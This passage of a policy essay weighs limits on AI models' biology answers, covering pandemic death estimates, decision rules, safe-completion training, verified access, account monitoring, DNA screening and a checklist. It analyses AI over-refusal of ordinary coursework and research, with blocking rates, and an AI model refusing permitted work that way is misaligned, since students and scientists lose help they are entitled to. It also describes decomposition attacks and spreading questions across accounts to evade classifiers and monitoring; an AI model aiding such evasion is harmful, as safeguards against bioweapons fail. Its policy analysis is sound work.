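### The tail on the other side

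Natural pandemics can be extremely deadly in rare cases too, and the knowledge that helps an attacker also helps people make vaccines, track variants and treat patients. If limiting that knowledge in AI models weakens those defences even slightly, the additional deaths should be counted as a harm of the limit.

Natural pandemics are often roughly estimated to kill two million people a year on long-run average. Marani and colleagues give no such average, because their power law has no finite one without a cut-off. The estimate by Glennerster and colleagues implies far fewer deaths. Their figure of $519 billion a year assumes that the value of a life will grow, and without that growth it is about $311 billion. Dividing $311 billion by $1.3 million per death gives about 240,000 deaths a year.

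The best support for the higher figure comes from *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential* (Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues, 2023). It simulated the coming year 100,000 times and found an average of 2.5 million deaths from pandemic influenza and new coronaviruses, which is close to Vasco Grilo's historical average of 2.36 million.

The two studies' estimates differ tenfold partly because they assume different frequencies for severe pandemics. Madhav and colleagues put the yearly chance of one at least as deadly as COVID-19 at 2–3%. Glennerster and colleagues put it at about 1%, based on the number of epidemics in the most recent 20 years of their data, which was low by historical standards. Righetti also points out that their method appears to measure deaths per year rather than per epidemic, so it may count only part of a pandemic that lasts two or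 three years. Two million is therefore defensible but towards the high end. Outsiders can't fully check the higher estimate because part of the simulation code is proprietary.

If natural pandemics kill two million people a year, a limit that raises those deaths by one part in 10,000 causes 200 more, which exceeds the 144 lives it saves in the worked example. If they kill 240,000 a year, the same proportional increase causes only 24 more deaths, and the limit keeps most of its benefit. An increase of about one part in 14,000 would cancel the whole benefit at the higher death toll, compared with one part in 1,700 at the lower.

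Glennerster and colleagues use an estimate that COVID-19 killed about 21 million people from 2020 to 2022, which is nearly 20,000 a day. If a vaccine could have prevented half of the deaths on an average day, getting it about five hours later would have raised the total by one ten-thousandth. So a restriction that prevented one ten-thousandth of pandemic deaths could cause as many deaths as it prevented if it also delayed the response to each pandemic by about five hours.

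Whether a limit causes any such delay depends on what it covers. Refusing textbook explanations probably delays defence very little, just as it delays almost no medicines. A limit on whole research subjects, such as Fable 5's limit on virology, could plausibly delay defence by an afternoon. But its benefit is also larger than 144 deaths prevented if the estimate of H is right, because g and u are higher for research help. Fallback to another model and access for vetted scientists would both reduce the delay. Nobody has measured how a limit affects pandemic response, and this estimate is less certain than any of the others.

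Counting rare, extreme pandemics also increases the offset. The simulations of Madhav and colleagues imply that at least 30% of expected deaths come from pandemics that kill more than 110 million people. A defender of limits who includes epidemics of that size when estimating H has to include them in the offset too. Better defences would also reduce deaths from an engineered epidemic, so a limit that weakens those defences loses part of its own benefit.

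### Whether the argument proves too much

Critics object that the case for withholding general biology knowledge in AI models would also justify removing textbooks from medical libraries. Textbooks explain how viruses evade immunity, a would-be attacker can read them, and a pandemic could kill millions. Almost nobody accepts that the textbooks should be removed, so critics infer that something is wrong with the argument.

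Defenders reply that one more restriction should be judged by its marginal effect, the difference it makes when everything else stays the same. If one model refuses to explain virology, students lose a few minutes because they still have the textbooks, whereas taking the textbooks away would end the world's supply of doctors and virologists.

The full test gives the sensible answer about textbooks. Suppose withdrawing every textbook prevented all 14,000 deaths a year in Righetti's coaching scenario. If natural pandemics kill two million people a year, losing most virology education would only have to raise that toll by 0.7% to cancel the gain, and the real increase would surely be far larger. So the objection defeats the short version of the argument, which rests only on how terrible a pandemic would be, but not the version that includes u and C.

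However, the textbooks that keep C small also keep u small, which weakens this reply. It works better for troubleshooting and other help that no book provides, because there the model adds something.

Anyone who wants to restrict AI explanations because they help novices should also explain why laboratory videos can stay online, since the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial preferred YouTube to any single AI model. One possible answer is that removing videos is much harder than blocking a model's answers, but that concerns e and C rather than danger.

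### Three rules for deciding

The calculation so far uses the expected-value rule, which compares average harm with average cost. For textbook explanations, the rule favours answering, clearly at the working values and by a smaller margin when we use means instead of medians. For advanced research help, where u may be close to 1 for a few months, the rule can easily favour a limit.

Expected value fails when its inputs are little better than guesses, because multiplying four guesses gives a precise-looking number that may be wrong by a factor of a hundred. It also ignores how losses are distributed, so a billion people losing a dollar each can count the same as a few thousand virologists losing their best research tool. And a tiny probability of a large enough catastrophe can outweigh every ordinary consideration, which is a reason to distrust expected value when nobody can estimate that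 probability.

Under a strong precautionary rule, a developer should withhold biology knowledge unless it can show that answering is safe. No developer could show that for a textbook explanation, since any fact might help someone cause harm, so the rule leads to the broad limit. The rule has some appeal because a pandemic is irreversible, while a developer can loosen an excessive limit within weeks.

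But the strong form would also rule out textbooks, and it provides no way to choose when both options carry a risk of catastrophe. In Righetti's virus-discovery scenario, an epidemic has a 1.3% chance of occurring each year and about a 5% chance of killing more than 100 million people if it does, so the yearly chance of an epidemic that deadly is about 0.07%. Madhav and colleagues put the yearly chance of a natural pandemic that kills at least 110 million at 0.5%, about eight times as high. A developer that wants above all to avoid the worst case might therefore have more reason to help vaccine researchers than to refuse them.

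Under a weaker form of precaution, developers would only have to avoid treating uncertainty as evidence of safety. This is sound advice, and developers already follow it if they estimate harm using means instead of medians, because wide uncertainty then raises the estimate.

The third rule sets a cap on catastrophic risk that developers have to stay below, whatever the cost. The cap could use OpenAI's definition of "severe harm" for the size of the catastrophe, but someone would still have to choose the maximum probability. Suppose a regulator decides that no model may raise the yearly chance of an epidemic by more than 0.1 percentage points. The unrestricted coaching model in Righetti's scenario raises it by 0.9 points, so its developer would have to remove about 89% of the added risk.

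Even with the worked example's generous inputs, withholding textbook explanations removes only 1.2% of the added risk, which leaves 0.89 points. To meet the cap, the developer would need much stronger measures against other kinds of help. By the experts' estimates, the package of safeguards in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey would be roughly enough. After a reduction of that size, refusing textbook questions would matter only if the model were still very slightly above the cap.

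Caps suit people who think some risks are unacceptable whatever the benefits, and they stop a developer from justifying a large danger with many small conveniences. But the estimates are too rough to enforce caps. Righetti's 90% range for the yearly chance of an epidemic in the AI scenario runs from 0.15% to about 13%, so a model could be well below almost any reasonable cap or far above it. A separate cap for each model also lets the total risk grow as more developers release models that reach the cap. And a cap gives developers no reason to reduce a risk that is already just below it, even when doing so would have almost no downside.

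## Choosing between broad limits, narrow limits and verified access

A broad limit can do more good than harm and still be the wrong choice, because a narrower limit might provide nearly all of the benefit with much less harm. A developer therefore has to compare a broad limit with the next-best policy as well as with no limit. This requires estimating how many more deaths each widening of the limit would prevent and how much it would harm the people newly affected.

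### What each widening adds

Suppose a developer first blocks hazardous detail, then also blocks dual-use research methods, and finally blocks textbook explanations too. Nobody has measured how H divides among the three, so this example assumes shares of 60%, 35% and 5%. It also assumes that H is 12,000 deaths a year and e is 80%. The value of u is 0.30 for the first two steps and 0.02 for textbook explanations.

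| Step | Further deaths averted a year | Further cost, in equivalent deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Block hazardous detail | About 1,700 | About 1 |
| Add dual-use research | About 1,000 | 33–239 |
| Add textbook explanations | About 10 | 114–229 |

The first cost is based on an assumed loss of 50 hours a year for each of 5,000 specialists, at $50 an hour. The second combines the earlier estimates for scientists' wasted time and delayed drugs. The third is the cost of refusing everyday questions without a fallback.

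The developer would do better to stop after the second step than to adopt the full policy. The full policy is much better than no limit, since it averts about 2,700 deaths a year and does harm equivalent to at most 470. But its last step does at least 11 times as much harm as it prevents. Even if H is 50,000, that step averts only about 40 deaths.

The second step, restricting dual-use research, is the hardest to judge. If H is 650, it averts about 55 deaths a year, which is within the range of the harm it causes. Policies that reduce that harm, or provide the same protection another way, therefore deserve the most attention.

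### Blocking only hazardous detail

Under a narrow limit, the developer writes rules for a short list of dangerous topics, trains a classifier to block those topics, and lets the model answer everything else. Anthropic used this approach before Fable 5. The student gets a full answer about immune evasion, and most virologists rarely notice the limit.

The main objection is that an attacker can split a dangerous request into harmless-looking questions and combine the answers. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, calls these decomposition attacks. One of Wybitul's examples of such a question is which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise, which is very close to what the student wants to know.

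An attacker may get past a narrow classifier by splitting a harmful request into smaller questions. This is a weakness when the questions involve troubleshooting or experimental design, but it is a poor reason to block textbook explanations, which the attacker can look up elsewhere. The difficult part is combining the answers into a workable plan, and if the attacker asks the model to do that, the classifier has another chance to block the request.

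### Safe completion

Refusal training teaches a model to either answer or decline. For GPT-5, OpenAI replaced it with safe completion, in which the model gives as much help as the safety rules allow. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain the two stages of training. The model first learns from examples to choose among a full answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. It then practises on more prompts, and an automated system scores each answer from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and for safety:

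**Reward = helpfulness × safety**

Suppose someone asks a model for dangerous instructions. A complete answer might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, for an overall reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A general overview that nobody could use as a procedure might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6, so the model learns to prefer the overview.

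OpenAI also changed the rules behind the safety score. Its policy for illicit requests used to depend on whether the user seemed to want instructions for wrongdoing, but now depends on whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier.

Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training on 620 prompts related to biological risk, some of which were harmless. They compared two models that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion model was about as safe as the refusal-trained one and scored roughly half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. GPT-5 Thinking also did better than the older o3 on both measures. Among GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers, 14.7% had the potential for moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

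Those two percentages are shares of the unsafe answers, so they show that the failures became milder but not how common they were. GPT-5 and o3 also differ in many ways besides safety training, so the controlled comparison is better evidence for the method. An AI system graded the answers, but human reviewers reached similar conclusions about illicit requests in general. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for its refusal-trained counterpart, and found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of pairs and less helpful in 30%.

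Safe completion suits general biology because the model can fully explain how immune evasion works and withhold only the detail that would help someone exploit it. It is less effective when someone splits a harmful request into harmless-looking questions, because training scores each answer separately. It could also lead to more answers with gaps that students don't notice. The training reward partly counteracts this by counting an openly explained refusal as helpful.

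### Verified access

A vaccine developer and an attacker can ask the same question about research methods, and the wording may not show which of them is asking. Wybitul proposes using evidence from outside the conversation. Experts would sort sensitive knowledge into categories and decide what proof each one requires. A classifier would identify which category an answer falls into. If the user lacked the right credential, the system could refuse and explain how to get access, or allow a borderline answer and log it for review. Proof of identity, which costs less than $2 per person, would be enough for moderate risks, while high risks would require something like a biosafety certificate.

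If a developer asks for verification only where its model would otherwise refuse, legitimate users gain a way to get an answer and lose nothing. But Wybitul would also require verification for some answers that are now freely available, to make decomposition harder. Wybitul estimates that even a crude version covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. That is an average across all chatbot users, and a virologist might need verification for almost every question.

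Wybitul's sample categories also put viral surface proteins at the highest risk level. A student would then need a biosafety certificate to learn material found in an immunology textbook. Verified access is a narrow policy only if its restricted categories exclude general biology knowledge.

Anthropic offers verified access to Claude Mythos 5.2 through its Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* compares the model with Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with tighter safeguards. On a test of scientific research by AI agents, Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6%. Anthropic attributes such gaps to Fable's safeguards, which apparently reduce performance only slightly across science as a whole. However, an average can hide large losses in virology.

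In protein design, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 82.6%. A vetted protein designer therefore gains mainly from fewer blocks and only slightly from a stronger model. According to Anthropic's *Rare disease research grants*, projects likely to run into the biology classifiers could also be eligible for case-by-case exemptions.

OpenAI runs several access programmes for biology research. The one described in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers its mainline models and accepts only organisations. Members must have controls against insider threats, put a named person in charge of those controls, and report suspected misuse within 24 hours. The *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives selected institutions more detailed answers in dual-use areas but still blocks requests associated with weapons. In describing this programme, OpenAI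 concedes that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". GPT-Rosalind, a specialised model, has its own trusted-access scheme. Selected biodefence developers and government partners get the model free, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*.

Verified access could greatly improve the second step in the table. If it restored full use to four fifths of the affected scientists, the harm from that step would fall from 33–239 equivalent deaths a year to about 7–48, not counting the time people spend applying. The step would keep most of its benefit as long as few attackers qualified for access.

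### How verified access fails

Verified access most easily excludes people without an institution. OpenAI's approved uses include "institutionally supervised scientific education", so a university could apply on behalf of a course, but independent researchers and people studying alone have no way to get access. A small laboratory may also hesitate to accept the terms, which require most members to cover OpenAI's liabilities to third parties if someone breaks the rules using their access. Approval rates would not reveal much of this exclusion, because people who know they are ineligible do not apply. To measure it, a developer would have to survey researchers who never applied, or look for users who repeatedly hit the biology limit and then leave.

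Researchers outside rich countries can wait longer for access or lack the required documents. When OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind on 16 April 2026, only qualified customers in the United States could use it (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*). Eligible organisations elsewhere had to wait nearly five months, until 11 September (OpenAI, 2026, *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*). Wybitul acknowledges that some certificates don't exist in every country, and suggests manual approval for people who cannot get them. Comparing each country's approvals with its number of working biologists would show whether those people were being approved.

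Slow approval does the most damage in an emergency. If cases double every week, an agency that waits three weeks for access faces eight times as many cases by the time it is approved. A developer can reduce this risk by approving public-health agencies before an outbreak. It should publish the slowest approval times as well as the median, since the median can be short even when some applicants wait for months.

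Verification also reduces users' privacy because it links their real names to records of their questions. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, which a company with an unpublished drug target may not accept. Anthropic plans an alternative that would run automated monitoring on records stored in the customer's own systems. Until it is ready, eligible cybersecurity customers with existing zero-retention agreements can keep them, but Anthropic mentions no such exception for life scientists. If organisations apply and then withdraw when they see the data terms, that would be a sign that retention is deterring them.

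Finally, a credential confirms who someone is or where they work, but is weak evidence of what they intend. The users in Anthropic's five biology cases were working scientists, and many would look respectable on an application form. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Andrew Weber, who reviewed Anthropic's report before its release, calling the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. Gregory Koblentz was more cautious and did not find the research suspicious in itself. His reading is a problem for verification too, because an application reviewer would have had no better evidence than the experts who disagreed.

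By Righetti's figures, biologists with doctorates account for only about 12% of the attack probability that AI coaching adds. If all of them had access and nobody else did, verified access would still remove about 88% of the added probability. That is encouraging about lone attackers, but it does not apply to the well-resourced teams that Anthropic worries about most, since such a team probably includes someone with good credentials.

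### Account monitoring

A safety classifier usually judges one request or conversation, whereas account monitoring looks for patterns over weeks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, monitoring can identify someone who is systematically gathering information for a weapon even if no single prompt triggers a filter. This addresses decomposition, where a user splits a harmful request into harmless-looking ones, without affecting a student who asks a single question about immune evasion.

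Monitoring often detects misuse only after the model has helped. Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft the poxvirus grant application, and a later ban could not undo that. An attacker can also avoid detection by spreading questions over several accounts. Monitoring may also flag innocent users, since a graduate student writing a thesis on one virus can look like someone gathering information for a weapon. It is therefore more useful for projects that take many sessions than for cases where a single answer is dangerous.

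Anthropic's published cases show that monitoring can find such projects, but not how many it misses. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse in biology and six other areas, and all but one of its cases involved models less capable than the Fable and Mythos classes. This could mean tighter limits deterred misuse of the newest models, but those models were available for only part of the reporting period, and Mythos only to a few organisations.

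### Screening DNA orders

Someone who has designed a virus on a computer still has to turn the design into physical material. Many laboratories order custom DNA from specialist companies. Under synthesis screening, these companies compare each order with databases of dangerous sequences and check that the customer has a legitimate reason for ordering.

Unlike any limit inside a model, screening DNA orders works wherever the attacker got the information. An order triggers the same check whether its sender consulted Claude, a downloaded model or a library. The low value of u, which undermines a single developer's refusals, therefore doesn't weaken screening. Screening also doesn't restrict students, who can learn how viruses evade immunity without ordering any DNA.

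Screening also has gaps. The Frontier Model Forum notes that databases may miss some dangerous orders, and that when it wrote its brief, the law did not require screening, so some companies did none. Screening also does not stop an attacker who gets a pathogen another way. AI developers cannot impose screening, but they can support it by sharing information about attempted misuse and helping to build better detection tools.

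Good screening weakens the case for a broad limit. If it halved H, each step in the table would avert half as many deaths but burden users just as much. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey thought mandatory screening combined with safeguards on models would remove most of the added risk.

The policy research organisation RAND recommends using several such barriers together. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* describes nine measures, from controls on materials to detecting misuse and preparing public health systems. RAND also proposes tiered access to the biological datasets most open to misuse. Axios notes that restricting public data could slow science, a drawback that screening mostly avoids.

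### Measuring usefulness and risk together

A developer choosing among these policies needs to know how a safeguard affects useful work and dangerous requests at the same time. Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, proposes a way to measure both, using "uplift" to mean a change in test scores instead of a change in what a person can do. The method reports four results separately:

- accuracy on ordinary biology tasks
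- correct answers delivered on questions about hazardous knowledge
- the share of legitimate requests that safeguards interfere with
- selectivity, or the interference rate for dual-use requests minus the rate for similar benign ones

The tester caps interference with legitimate requests at 20% in the main analysis, then looks for selective safeguards that stay below that cap. The tester also separates the developer's own blocks from those of any filter another company adds.

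Mahato tested six combinations of two models and three added filters. Two passed, both using Claude Opus 4.5, but all of their selectivity came from Anthropic's own safeguards, which blocked all 47 dual-use requests and 21 of the 47 matching benign ones, a difference of 55.3 percentage points. Of the added filters in the two passing combinations, one changed nothing and the other lowered that difference by 4.3 points because it interfered with two more benign requests.

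The combinations passed because Mahato's ceiling applied to ordinary laboratory questions, and the safeguards interfered with fewer than 4% of those. In a second test, with 104 new pairs of questions, Mahato applied the ceiling to benign questions that resembled dangerous ones, and both combinations failed. Anthropic's safeguards on their own blocked 92 of the 104 requests that a model should refuse and 31 of the 104 benign ones.

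These results suggest that a developer should set its ceiling using harmless questions close to the boundary, since an average over all of biology can hide heavy blocking there. The test also makes the burden look smaller than it is because it used equal numbers of harmless and hazardous questions. If harmless questions near the boundary outnumber hazardous ones by 1,000 to 1 in real use, the same rates would mean about 340 harmless questions blocked for every hazardous one blocked. A company that builds a biology tutor on a strict model cannot fix this by improving its own filter, because Anthropic's block comes first.

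The study does not show that any safeguard reduces biological risk, and Mahato does not claim that it does. Its main test covers only two models, both now old. Mahato also tried to use AI graders to measure how much information remained in edited answers. Graders that scored several criteria at once correctly judged the direction of an edit only 36–59% of the time, below the required 90%, though graders that considered one criterion at a time did better. The errors of the multi-criteria graders are a reason for caution about safe completion, whose success also depends on judging what an answer still contains.

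### The defence of a temporary broad limit

Anthropic defends Fable 5's launch limit by saying that making a narrower classifier resistant to jailbreaks would have delayed the release. Biologists lost almost nothing under the limit compared with a delayed launch, since they would have used Opus either way.

That argument no longer holds once a more precise classifier is ready. By the earlier estimates for a billion users, fallback costs $300 million a year at the June rate and $60 million at a lower rate. Keeping the broad version a month longer than necessary would therefore waste about $20 million, not counting researchers' losses.

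The developer also decides when to start work on the better classifier. If the developer starts late, it can cause the delay it then cites to justify the limit. A published end date would reduce this problem, because the developer would have to finish the work or publicly explain why it had not.

The defence does not justify the limits that remain after the temporary period. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the August version still barred dual-use work in virology and toxicology. Anthropic has to justify that limit by the harm it prevents, since the model is already on the market.

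### A checklist for reviewing a limit

A reviewer should first write down what the limit covers, which users it affects, whether they get a fallback, and which narrower policy is the best alternative. The developer should then publish the measurements below. The numerical thresholds are suggestions, except for the 20% ceiling, which comes from Mahato.

| What to measure | How often | Narrow the limit if | Widen the limit if |
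|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate requests blocked, separately for students, clinicians and researchers | Monthly, and after each classifier change | Blocks exceed 20% of benign questions near the boundary or 1% of ordinary coursework | Never on this result alone |
| Hazardous requests answered, including disguised and split ones | Monthly, and after each classifier change | A narrower version answers no more of them | The share rises and a more precise classifier cannot reduce it |
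| The same help from books, search engines and other models | Every three months, and when a leading open-weight model appears | Other sources freely give equal help | The model gains a dangerous ability that no other source offers |
| Uplift from the restricted knowledge in a controlled trial | Before each major release | A trial large enough to detect a useful gain finds none | The trial finds a clear gain |
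| Approval times, exclusions and misuse under verified access | Every three months | Typical approval takes over two weeks, or legitimate groups have no way to apply | Verified users misuse the model and closer monitoring does not stop them |
| DNA screening and other outside defences | Yearly | Better defences substantially lower H | Defences weaken or attempted attacks increase |

Monthly tests are reasonable because a developer can change its safeguards within a week, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 5.5. Tests of ability also become outdated. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticises Anthropic for developing no new automated tests for one of its main chemical and biological risk thresholds since at least 28 May 2026. The reviewers also estimate that in one comparison, people had two to ten times the model's resources, which could make the model look less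 capable than it is. An outside group should therefore repeat the most important measurements and give the model a realistic budget.

Before seeing any results, the developer should decide which ones would lead it to change the limit. Otherwise it can justify keeping the limit whatever the results, by treating few blocked attacks as proof of deterrence and many as proof of danger.

A temporary limit on general biology knowledge should end automatically after 90 days unless the developer publishes evidence for renewing it. Anthropic took 59 days to narrow Fable 5's classifier, so 90 days is achievable. A limit on dual-use research should end for any ability that open-weight models have matched, unless the developer can show that refusals still stop a meaningful number of people. A limit on hazardous detail has so few drawbacks that it needs no end date, but the developer should check every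 year that its list of topics has not grown to include ordinary biology.
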